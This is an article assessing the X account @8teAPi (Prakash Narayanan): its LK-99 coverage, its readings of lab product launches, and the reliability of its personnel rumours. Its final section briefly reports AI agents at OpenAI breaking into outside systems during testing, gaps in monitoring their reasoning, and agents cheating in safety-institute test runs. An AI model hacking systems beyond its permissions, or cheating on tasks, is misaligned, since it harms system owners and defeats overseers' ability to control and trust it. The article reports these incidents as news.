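# Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) on frontier AI labs: strategy, personnel and rumour

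## The account and how it became known

Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) is a pseudonymous account on X (formerly Twitter) whose owner does not give a legal identity. It comments on frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, and covers their releases, their apparent plans, and who has joined or left. Some of its material starts from public news and some from rumour, and a reader who sees only a single post may have to work out which.

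Five frontier AI labs are relevant here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the Llama models and let outside developers download them. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok. The account has posted about OpenAI's video generator Sora and its GPT-4o model, and about Google's I/O developer conference.

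### Formats and stated aims

Besides writing posts, the account has hosted live audio on X and a podcast, *Emergent Behavior*. The podcast network Turpentine produces the show and bills the host only as @8teAPi. The show's description gives an interviewer's purpose: conversations with people who build things in AI, and "questions that we don't actually know the answers to". It does not mention private sources or promise news from inside the labs, so it neither supports nor undermines any claim of inside knowledge that the account makes on X.

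The first episode, with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, came out on 8 March 2024. Most of the later guests were founders of small companies. One pair wanted to use AI to induce lucid dreams, another guest had built a meme generator, and another sold an app for improving one's looks. The big labs came up more indirectly. Patel's episode has segments on the cost of training GPT models and on how the chip maker Nvidia plans to stay ahead. In June 2024 the account interviewed Justin Junyang Lin of Qwen, the family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Turpentine's notes for that episode list a segment on hiring and team dynamics, which is close to the subject that first brought the account attention.

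The show then largely stopped. A directory entry for Turpentine's *Emergent Behavior* (2024) lists 18 episodes, 16 of them from 2024. The other two, from October 2025, feature the creator of the video game Factorio and an astronomer who searches for alien megastructures. So the account has made most of its claims about the labs in posts on X, which are harder to recover than podcast episodes.

### The LK-99 affair

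The account's earliest documented success concerned a material called LK-99 rather than AI. On 22 July 2023 researchers in South Korea posted two papers claiming that LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. All known superconductors need deep cold or enormous pressure, which keeps them out of most everyday uses. A material that needed neither could make power lines more efficient and MRI scanners cheaper, as Physics World explained that week.

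LK-99 is a form of lead apatite, a phosphate mineral, in which copper atoms replace some of the lead. In the abstract of the first paper, reproduced in a forum thread titled *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity*, the researchers proposed that the copper shrinks the crystal by 0.48 per cent, and that the resulting stress distorts the structure and creates what they called superconducting quantum wells. They said the superconductivity survived up to at least 127 °C, well above the boiling point of water.

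Many physicists doubted the claims from the start. Other groups had recently retracted similar ones, and the video evidence was weak because one corner of the sample never left the surface as it tipped up over a magnet. Even full levitation would not have proved superconductivity, since some ordinary materials, such as pyrolytic graphite, also float over magnets. Still, the papers caused a viral frenzy within hours, according to Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical*.

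Part of the appeal was that anyone with a decent furnace could try it. The recipe, as the chemist Derek Lowe described it in a column quoted at length in the forum thread, was to grind two easily made compounds together in equal proportions, seal the powder in an evacuated quartz tube and heat it to 925 °C. Lowe expected the claim to be either refuted or confirmed very quickly. For a few weeks, people with no laboratory could follow the attempts on Twitter.

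Daum News' *[EXCLUSIVE] The man behind the LK-99 superconductor controversy* described the LK-99 team as "largely shrouded in mystery" because many of its members held no academic post. The lead author, Sukbae Lee, ran a private company in southern Seoul called the Quantum Energy Research Centre. Very little about the team was available in English, and the two papers it released on the same day differed on who belonged to it.

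### Two papers, two lists of authors

Both papers were preprints, which researchers post publicly before other scientists have reviewed them. The first, "The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor", named Lee, his colleague Ji-Hoon Kim, and Young-Wan Kwon of Korea University. About two and a half hours later came the second, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), which reported that the material levitated under everyday conditions. It had six authors, and Kwon was not one of them. There was also an earlier paper, which a Korean crystal-growth journal had accepted in April and which hardly anyone abroad had noticed. Side by side, the three lists look like this:

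| Author | Korean journal, April 2023 | First preprint, 22 July | Second preprint, 22 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukbae Lee | yes | yes | yes |
| Ji-Hoon Kim | yes | yes | yes |
| Young-Wan Kwon | yes | yes | no |
| Sungyeon Im | yes | no | yes |
| SooMin An | yes | no | yes |
| Keun Ho Auh | yes | no | yes |
| Hyun-Tak Kim | no | no | yes |

The second preprint lists the same authors as the April paper, except that Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, replaces Kwon.

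Lee said that Kwon had published the research without his consent. Hyun-Tak Kim agreed, telling The Flat Hat, the William & Mary student newspaper, that Kwon had submitted the three-author paper without Lee. The newspaper also reported that Kwon had worked with the team only until the previous winter. Gizmodo, citing an interview with Bloomberg, reported Hyun-Tak Kim's explanation that the group posted the second preprint because Kwon had posted the original manuscript. Gizmodo also reported an investigation at Korea University, where Kwon was on the faculty, and got no immediate reply from Kwon or the school. Because the claims about how the two papers came to be posted come from Lee and Hyun-Tak Kim, Kwon's opponents in the quarrel, they are good evidence that there was a quarrel but weaker evidence about who was right.

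### "Serving the K-drama"

The account covered this part of the story. While laboratories were still trying to reproduce the material, the X user altryne wrote a list of accounts for newcomers to follow on LK-99. Altryne credited @8teAPi with "serving the K-drama" (a K-drama is a Korean television serial), called it "legit", and listed what it covered: who fired whom, who joined when and how long they had worked on the material, who Lee, Kim and Kwon were, and why Kwon had released the first paper.

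The list also included @sanxiyn, whom Altryne recommended as the person "on the ground". @sanxiyn translated and explained Korean newspapers and web forums, and was about to visit the country's biggest library to read an academic's publications that were not online. Another user on the list was passing on screenshots from the Chinese app WeChat. A third had posted from the conference where Kwon gave an unannounced talk on the findings, and had then stopped posting.

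The account was first known for telling the human story well and keeping track of the people in it. Altryne referred readers to someone else for translation and for checking against Korean originals. That doesn't mean the account got things wrong. "Legit" is a compliment, but it could mean that the story was true or that it was good entertainment, and the entry reads more like the second. The entry is also one enthusiast's opinion, from a list that ended with a request for the names of others readers trusted.

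Altryne was not alone in following the affair as a serial, which was also called a "soap opera" in the forum thread in the same days. According to the thread, the account, Alex Volkov and Andrew McCalip, all prominent in the discussion of LK-99 on Twitter, hosted a live audio conversation there on 30 July that ran for more than two hours. They discussed the state of the claims, the attempts to reproduce them, and where to find equipment and materials. The account's part in the affair therefore went somewhat beyond gossip. Only people logged in to the platform could play the recording, which illustrates why so little of what the account said that summer can now be checked.

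### Inside reports, inferences and speculation

Altryne's summary mixes questions that need different kinds of evidence. Author lists, patents and university records can partly establish who joined when. Finding out who fired whom usually requires a person who was there. The question of why Kwon posted the paper is about his motives. The account mixes the same kinds of questions whenever it writes about an AI company, so it helps to name them, and LK-99 provides a real example of each.

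An *inside report* is a claim presented as based on private information from people close to a company. The Korea Herald's *[KH explains] LK-99* carried one, in which an anonymous source "familiar with the matter" suggested that a dispute within the team had probably pushed the research out before there was compelling evidence for it. Readers cannot question such a source, so they depend on the newspaper's judgement of how much the person knew. The source's quoted argument was that the two preprints had different authors and explained the results differently. Anyone could have seen this in the preprints, so the private information added less to the report than "familiar with the matter" implies.

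The claim of a dispute gained support from *confirmation*, meaning later evidence from a named person, a company, a document or a news organisation with its own sources. Lee and Hyun-Tak Kim, who were both in a position to know, spoke under their own names, though neither was neutral.

An *inference* is a conclusion drawn from public facts. It may be wrong, but a reader can check it against the same facts. From the table above one can safely infer that by 22 July Lee's group no longer counted Kwon as a co-author. The Flat Hat reported that Kwon had stopped working with the team the previous winter, which is evidence against a falling-out between April and July. His name may still be on the April paper because of work he had done earlier.

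The most popular speculation that summer was that Kwon rushed out a paper with three authors because no more than three people can share a Nobel Prize. The limit is real and the paper did have three authors, but neither fact shows what Kwon wanted. The Korea Herald's source said only that Kwon "might have hoped" for this, and a student journal at Bowdoin College later called it a popular rumour. Vice attributed the observation about the three-person limit to an unnamed Twitter user, so there is no ground for crediting it to Ate-a-Pi, even though the account was known for the K-drama.

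The anonymous source in the Korea Herald gave both the inside report and the speculation in the same conversation. People close to events also guess, and their guesses about someone else's motives are still guesses, even when they have good access.

### How it ended

For a few days at the start of August, the claim seemed to be gaining ground. On 1 August, two researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China posted a video of a flake of LK-99, made in their own laboratory, partly lifting over a magnet. The same day, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California released a theoretical paper. She calculated that the material's electronic structure would have a feature common in known high-temperature superconductors, but only if the copper settled in a position it was less likely to take. Prices on Manifold and Polymarket, two sites where people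 bet on future events, shifted in response.

The University of Illinois (2023), quoting the journal *Nature*, noted that after dozens of attempts to reproduce the LK-99 result, many specialists were confident that the material was not a room-temperature superconductor. Prashant Jain, a professor at the university, had helped identify an effect that confounded the measurements. Daum News' *More scientists say LK-99 'is not a superconductor'* reported evidence, cited by *Nature*, from the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Germany that pointed to impurities in the samples. The excitement was over by the time Scientific American published *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That’s Fine*.

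The quarrel over the author lists was still real. An account that followed the people could have reported every hiring and departure correctly, even though the discovery at the centre of its story never happened.

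## Product launches and company strategy

Companies launch products in public, so anyone can see the events Ate-a-Pi discusses and judge whether the account's conclusions follow. Inferring a company's motives from a launch is still difficult, because the same product may both advance a long-term research plan and be meant to disrupt a rival.

Only one of the account's posts about a frontier lab has turned up outside X, and that copy is shortened. The post is about the Google I/O conference. The TBPN Timeline Archive (2026), which pairs screenshots of X posts with clips from the technology talk show TBPN, dates it 19 May 2026, the day of the main presentation.

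### Google I/O, May 2026

Google spent more than two hours on announcements that day. They included a redesigned search bar, forthcoming AI glasses and "Ask YouTube", a feature that answers questions with text and the videos it drew on, according to Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026). Google also announced two new models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a fast model for running agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Glitchwire's *Google Unveils Gemini Omni* reported that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, presented Omni as a model that creates any output from any input. In the demonstrations, users could put in text, pictures, sound or existing footage, but the model produced only video.

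Hassabis ended the show by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line and that he wanted to be authentic about his thinking on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most things.

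Ate-a-Pi's post is a list of short notes. The first is just "underwhelming", and the second reads "impression I got was that Demis thinks AGI will require world models". In the third, Hassabis is thinking of "literally any input - any output mod…", where the archived copy breaks off. The cut-off word is probably "modality" or "model", and either would match the sales pitch for Omni. Ate-a-Pi may have gone on to explain why the event was disappointing, but no full copy has turned up.

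A world model is an AI system's internal representation of how an environment behaves, which the system uses to predict what happens next. A robot with a good world model could predict that a glass pushed off a table will fall, without having to push it.

"Underwhelming" is a verdict on the event, and the note about world models is an inference about what one man believes, so either could be right while the other was wrong. The account presented the inference as an impression and did not hint at a private source.

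The inference fits what Hassabis had been saying in public for at least a year. *Google Strives to Make Gemini a ‘World Model’ at I/O Conference* (2025) reports that Google said at the 2025 conference that it wanted to turn Gemini into a world model. Hassabis described this as a system that could make plans and imagine new experiences by simulating parts of the world, as the brain does. In a podcast Google promoted, he discussed how world models help AI understand reality. His example was Genie 3, a DeepMind system that generates environments a user can explore. On stage in 2026, he called Omni a step towards AGI.

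The account therefore had the direction right, but "require" goes a little further than the evidence, because it means that AGI cannot arrive without world models. Hassabis's statements show that he wants to build them and expects them to help, but not that he rules out every other route. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that, in an interview after the conference, he also described AI agents as a "practice run" for AGI, which he thought could arrive in four years or sooner. Someone who read that interview but skipped the Omni demonstration might have concluded that he thinks AGI will require better agents.

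Anyone who followed the 2025 conference could have formed the same impression a year earlier, so the post is better read as a fair summary of a known position than as a discovery about Google's plans.

Google also has an ordinary commercial reason to build Omni, since it owns YouTube, where a tool for making and editing video has obvious uses. Glitchwire thought the demonstrations pointed to something more practical than AGI. Much of the rest of the show looks like an effort to protect Google's existing products. Axios noted that Google had perhaps the deepest assets in AI, but also the most to defend against newer apps built around AI from the start. None of this contradicts the account, since Google can sell a video tool and learn about world models from the same work. But Omni alone is weak evidence of what Hassabis believes, much weaker than his own words.

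Others shared the account's verdict. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Google 'I' Hold the 'O'*, found the presentation "a bit underwhelming" and contrasted it with the year before, when Google had seemed to speed past its rivals. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes only about tools he can try himself, struggled to find much to write about because so many of the big announcements were "coming soon".

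The one major model that people could try straight away was Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its results were mixed. Google said that it beat the company's larger 3.1 Pro on several tests of coding and agent work, and ran four times as fast as other frontier models. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, noticed that it did a lot worse on other people's tests than on the ones Google had chosen to list. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, the figures were:

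| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 55.3 |

Flash was no cheaper than 3.1 Pro to run through those tests, and Google charged three times as much for it as for the previous Flash. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026), people comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them ranked it ninth for text, first in mathematics and 31st in coding. The coding result was odd for a model that Google was promoting for coding and agents. The larger 3.5 Pro was not due until the following month, and anyone who had tuned in hoping for a new best model had good reason to be disappointed.

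Other viewers of the same event wanted different things from it than the account did. Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* conceded that the releases were not flashy, but argued that filling gaps in Google's products and getting AI tools to people who will use them probably matters far more. Zvi reported that the policy writer Dean Ball was impressed enough by the releases' everyday usefulness to consider buying an Android phone.

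The quality of Google's later models cannot settle that disagreement. Ate-a-Pi called one presentation "underwhelming" compared with what they had hoped to see, and was not judging models Google had yet to release. The Intelligence Index scores models on test questions, while much of the show was about search, glasses and YouTube. Strong later results would count against a forecast that Google was falling behind for good, but the surviving lines contain no such forecast.

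### Sora

OpenAI announced Sora, which makes video from a written description, in February 2024, hours after Google had announced Gemini 1.5. *Sora What*, a long commentary posted on the forum LessWrong that month, identifies the most important technical disclosure as the fact that Sora is a diffusion transformer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Sora combines the two and builds a scene from small patches of video, roughly as a language model builds text from pieces of words. Otherwise, OpenAI seemed to have taken its usual approach of using an enormous amount of data and computing power.

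The account posted about Sora, but a search outside X found no copy of what it wrote. A copy may still exist, because such searches match X handles badly, but for now there is no forecast from the account to test.

Others drew different conclusions from the same clips. The AI researcher Jim Fan called Sora a "data-driven physics engine" and thought that OpenAI had probably trained it partly on footage from video-game software. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that such models understand the physical world, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeatedly pointed out errors in the clips' physics. The economist Tyler Cowen expected Sora to affect the media first, especially advertising. *Sora What*, however, predicted that text-to-video had a long way to go before it was of much practical use, and warned that even 50 cents a minute could be expensive if a user needed many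 attempts to get a usable clip.

OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until December 2024, when it opened access to ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 or $200 a month in most countries outside Europe. In *Sora*, Willison describes asking for a video of a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path. The pelican inexplicably turned into another one cycling the other way, but he did not mind much because the product was designed for editing and remixing clips.

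Sora 2 followed in September 2025, with speech, sound effects and an app. Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* treated the app as a rival to the existing social platforms. Sora 2 was popular but apparently very expensive to run. By Forbes' estimate, OpenAI's bill for it peaked at $15 million a day and each video cost roughly $1.30, which implies more than 11 million videos a day. Entertainment Strategy Guy, in *LLMs Have a Huge Cost Problem…and That’s Great News for Hollywood*, knew of no other estimate and suspected that this one was too low.

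In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora, its AI video app, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its AI video app* (2026) quotes an executive's explanation that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". Three months earlier, one of the newsletter's two writers had predicted that a deal with Disney would help make Sora the leading AI video app, while the other expected more from Meta's competing product, Vibes.

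A forecast that OpenAI would win the market for AI video would therefore have failed, but a claim about its research would be much harder to judge. When OpenAI launched the second version, it wrote that the team had been working on "world simulation", and that such systems would be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. The shutdown does not show that OpenAI changed its mind about this, because a company can close an app and keep the research behind it.

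OpenAI's wording is also very close to what Hassabis was saying about Gemini. If Omni was a sign that Google's AI chief believed in world models, Sora was an equally good sign that OpenAI did, yet OpenAI dropped the product. The account's reading of Google I/O therefore calls for caution, because a video model may show what a lab finds interesting but gives little idea of how much the lab will spend to continue.

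### GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google I/O. The model was twice as fast as its predecessor and cost half as much through the API, the service developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI also made it available to free ChatGPT users and demonstrated a new voice mode in which the model held a spoken conversation. Ate-a-Pi posted about the launch, but no copy of the account's conclusion has turned up outside X.

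Interconnects' *OpenAI and Her* suggested that week that OpenAI might be giving away its best model because it was worried about competition or because it had made a huge cut in its own costs. The public facts give some support to both explanations. A model that becomes faster and drops in price is probably cheaper to run, although a company can also sell at a loss. The timing suggests competition, because OpenAI had now made two big announcements right beside Google's, the earlier one being Sora, which appeared within hours of Gemini 1.5. But two cases are not many, and with so many launches in the field, some will coincide by chance.

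Marcus proposed a less flattering explanation in *GPT-4o hot take*. He argued that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had the model. GPT-4o scored only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, so OpenAI had presumably turned to new features because it did not know how to produce the next big gain in ability.

The first half of that held up, as GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, fifteen months later. But in September 2024 OpenAI contradicted the second half by releasing o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering and which was far better at mathematics and coding. Marcus was right that a product was missing but guessed wrong about the reason. Anyone who infers strategy from launches can make the same mistake, because companies choose what to show the public.

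GPT-4o's free access and voice proved more important than its test scores suggested. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Google's reply on the Tuesday, in 2024, was much like its 2026 event. According to *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day*, another LessWrong commentary, Google announced a new version of basically everything it had in AI, in a presentation that was neither exciting nor easy to follow. The announcements plausibly covered most of what OpenAI had shown, with wider distribution, and the commentary left open which company would seem to have won the week. A Google event described as "underwhelming" can therefore still include substantial announcements.

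### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

No claims by the account about the products, spending, research direction or competitive position of Anthropic, Meta or xAI have turned up outside X. The TBPN archive has several posts about Meta from the same days as the account's notes on Google, but other people wrote them. The archive keeps only a small selection of posts from X, so the lack of such claims there is weak evidence that the account said nothing about these companies.

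## Personnel claims, rumours and how far to trust them

Ate-a-Pi became known for tracking who had fallen out with whom, so its posts about people at the AI labs should be the best test of its reliability. But no dated post by the account about a hire, a departure or a leadership dispute at a frontier lab has turned up outside X. It may well have written some, but without them nobody can say how often it was right about people.

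The account's owner has given a little more information on air, including a remark about why researchers leave, but it helps to know first what a good personnel claim looks like.

### How to test a personnel rumour

Meta's hiring in June 2025 is a convenient example, though it has no known connection with the account. On 28 June, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers the day before: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Its sources were people with knowledge of the matter who stayed anonymous because Meta had not announced the hires. Fortune (2025) also reported that on 30 June Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a memo that named these four among 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

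Timing matters most, because naming Yu a week before the report would have been impressive, but doing so on 29 June would have shown only that the poster had read the news. X timestamps every post, so the timing is easy to check if the original is still up and much harder to check from a cropped screenshot.

The claim also has to be specific enough that it could prove wrong. By late June, anyone could have predicted that Meta would hire more people from OpenAI, because it had been doing so for weeks. Naming four people and where they are going is much riskier, since any of them might be staying.

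A claim's reliability also depends on who confirmed it. Zuckerberg knew first-hand whom he had hired. Ten websites repeating the original report would still amount to one source. A second news report based on its own anonymous sources is better, but it may be less independent than it looks, because the same person could have talked to both reporters, or to a reporter and the owner of a rumour account.

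One post can contain several claims, some true and others false. The same hiring spree produced a rumour that Meta was offering researchers $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that Meta was making such offers to his staff, but he was not a neutral source because he was losing staff to Meta. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta that month, denied that they had received signing bonuses of that size. An account that posted the right names along with the $100 million figure would deserve credit only for the names.

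### A rumour that OpenAI denied

The test is harder to apply when the rumour is about what a company has achieved. In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, Nolan (2025) described a rumour that spread on X in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The story does not concern Ate-a-Pi, but it started much as many rumours about the labs do, with employees dropping hints and outsiders trying to interpret them.

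A post by the writer Gwern Branwen contributed to it. OpenAI had recently shown o3, a reasoning model like o1. Branwen argued that such models could produce training data for even better ones, and that the rapid improvement might explain why OpenAI's employees had become "almost euphorically" optimistic on Twitter. He also suggested that OpenAI may have "broken out" and reached the point where o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research and development.

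When Branwen wrote the post, OpenAI had announced that it was testing o3 but had not announced anything like a breakout, so the post passes on timing. It is weaker on specificity, because no outcome would disprove the claim that a company "may have" broken out. The prediction about o4 and o5 is more concrete, but it has no date.

Nothing confirmed Branwen's explanation. The employees' optimism was the observation Branwen had set out to explain, so using it as proof too would count it twice. Statements from people with direct knowledge suggested otherwise. Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. On 20 January Altman wrote that OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x".

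Altman's denial is some evidence against the rumour, though he is not a neutral witness. A chief executive usually gains when people believe the company is ahead, and earlier that month he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, yet here he denied a rumour that flattered the company. He may also have wanted to avoid people being disappointed by the next product, which would be a reason to deny the more excited versions of the rumour even if the research was going well.

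Altman said that OpenAI had not built AGI, but Branwen had not claimed that it had. People had exaggerated Branwen's claim as they passed it on, so marking the original post as "contradicted" would confuse it with their versions.

Ate-a-Pi's record has the same problem, because so much of it survives second-hand. Altryne's recommendation lists the subjects the account covered but not what the account said about them, so it can't be used to check the account's accuracy.

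The note about Demis Hassabis and world models preserves the account's own words and concerns a person at a lab, but the claim was not early because his position was already public.

### Why a handful of old posts would not settle it

Suppose someone found 25 old posts by the account about hires and departures, quoted in newsletters and forums, and 20 were correct. That 80 per cent accuracy could be misleading if people were more likely to quote the correct claims. For example, the account might have made 100 such claims and got only 40 right. If others had quoted half of the correct claims and one in twelve of the wrong ones, the quoted posts would still include 20 hits and five misses.

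These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. People like to quote predictions that came true, while wrong rumours about job changes are usually forgotten within a week. The bias can also run the other way, since a spectacular mistake may be shared more widely than a routine success. An account's owner can also delete posts that turned out to be wrong. A fair count would need every personnel claim from a fixed period, collected directly from X, including those still unresolved.

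### The owner behind the handle

The account is less anonymous than it used to be. The website of AI:AM, a live morning show about AI, lists Prakash Narayanan as a host and links to @8teapi as his X account. The other host is Nathan Labenz, who also runs the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and was one of the outside testers of GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. As recently as February 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?* credited only the handle, alongside guests including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

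According to the show's site, Narayanan studied electrical engineering at Stanford, worked in investment banking and distressed debt in Asia, and used machine learning to score borrowers before large language models existed. The biography mentions no job at a frontier lab. He may know people who work at one, but his career gives no particular reason to assume so. Any claim of inside knowledge from the account would therefore need its own evidence.

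Knowing Narayanan's name makes it easier to understand his perspective. The site describes him as leaning "toward deployment" and the economic upside of AI, while Labenz leans towards research, safety and the risks. Readers can allow for this when Narayanan defends a company or plays down a critic.

The site also advertises its audience. It says Narayanan has 55,000 followers and lists Jeff Bezos, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among those who follow the hosts' accounts, without specifying who follows which host. This is promotional copy. It is evidence that people pay attention, but someone at a lab might follow an account because it is reliable, because it is funny, or to find out what people are saying about the lab. Although the site promotes its closeness to the labs, the same list calls Jerry Tworek a vice-president of OpenAI, which he left in January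 2026, probably because nobody updated the entry.

The site's sales pitch includes a more serious argument, that the people who know most about AI cannot describe it because lab leaders can't speak candidly, research goes unpublished and "leaks go pseudonymous". If so, ignoring rumours altogether would mean missing some real news. But this secrecy also makes rumours harder to trust, because employees who have to keep quiet can't confirm or correct what others write. The show's answer is to put people on the record, and one of its first guests after a relaunch in August 2026 had just left Google DeepMind.

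### Alex Turner's departure

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, published "Why I Left Google DeepMind" on 15 July. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), a set of highlights from the show, summarises what he told the hosts on 17 August. His account begins in February, when news broke that the US government was pressing Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Turner suspected that Google would give in to similar pressure and spent two months campaigning inside the company to prevent that.

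He persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief in support of Anthropic. He also drafted 25 pages of contract language limiting the autonomous use of force by both police and the military, and the use of AI to build profiles of people not already under investigation. Hassabis passed the draft to senior colleagues, but Turner says they had not read it when Google signed.

The conversation then turned to OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during testing that summer. Turner was scathing about it. Narayanan replied that every startup is held together with duct tape and that the biggest companies live with unfixed security holes. He argued that engineering is like this, and that researchers like Turner filter themselves out of organisations that work this way.

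That last remark, made on air and not in a post, is the closest thing to a personnel claim from the account's owner that has turned up. It does poorly on the test. Turner's departure had been public for a month, so there was nothing to predict, and "filter themselves out" could describe almost any safety researcher who resigns, whatever the reason.

It also doesn't fit Turner's own explanation very well. He described a fight over military contracts, not a distaste for messy engineering, and he stayed for two months to try to win it. People tend to give flattering accounts of why they quit, so Turner's version isn't conclusive. Narayanan could also be right about the general pattern, if the people who worry most about risk are more likely to leave and those who remain are more relaxed about it. Finding out would mean comparing those who left with those who stayed, which nobody on the show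 attempted.

Turner rejected the comparison with a startup, pointing out that OpenAI was ten years old and one of the most valuable companies in America. He called its conduct "negligent". The company had published hundreds of pages on monitoring its models' written reasoning, then discovered that it was not doing so in its own tests of agents.

Turner's claims also vary in reliability. He was there for the campaign inside DeepMind, and the people he named could contradict him. But he also criticised OpenAI employees who he said had known about the incidents and kept quiet, which he had never been in a position to see himself. Labenz conceded afterwards that neither he nor Turner really knew who had known what.

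Similar caution applies to Turner's accusation that Hassabis lied when he said DeepMind's principles had not changed. Anyone can check that Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that removed the specific prohibitions. Whether he was lying depends on what he believed, and Turner himself allowed that people can believe what is convenient.

### What others make of the account

No detailed assessment of the account by a named commentator has turned up. Altryne's 2023 "legit" comment, which was about LK-99, is still the clearest compliment.

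The most useful criticism comes from The Cognitive Revolution, a friendly source. In August 2026 Narayanan went through a partly redacted risk report that Anthropic had just published, which included a section on an unreleased model. He gave figures for how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and said the company would expect to be replacing its own staff at a threshold of 85 per cent. The Cognitive Revolution cautioned in its notes that these figures were Narayanan's reading of the report, that it had not verified them, and that nobody should quote them as established facts.

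His figures may be correct despite the warning, and readers can check them against the report where Anthropic did not redact it. But Labenz's own podcast would not vouch for the numbers, even though it had good reason to make his co-host look good. It is worth checking similar figures in the account's posts against the original document before repeating them.

Narayanan comes across better when he is asking the questions. When Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, came on the show to discuss agents that had misbehaved in tests, Narayanan pressed him on whether this was real misalignment or just a dumb model working down a list of options until it got to cheating. Gleave cited figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which found 19 incidents in 122 test runs, only one of them egregious. He added that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which makes agents more likely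 to cheat. Narayanan's question moved the discussion from alarming anecdotes to a rate, but his own account's record has no comparable figure.

The show has publicly corrected itself in its notes. The narration called a paper on ideas that spread between AI agents "new Anthropic research", but according to the notes it was a preprint with an Anthropic co-author. The show also corrected the narration's claim that researchers had stopped a cancer vaccine trial early, when the drug company Merck had said the trial would continue. Listeners who didn't open the notes would have missed both corrections. Neither mistake was Narayanan's, since the narration used a clone of Labenz's voice. There is no known correction by the account on X, or reply there to anyone who questioned its accuracy.
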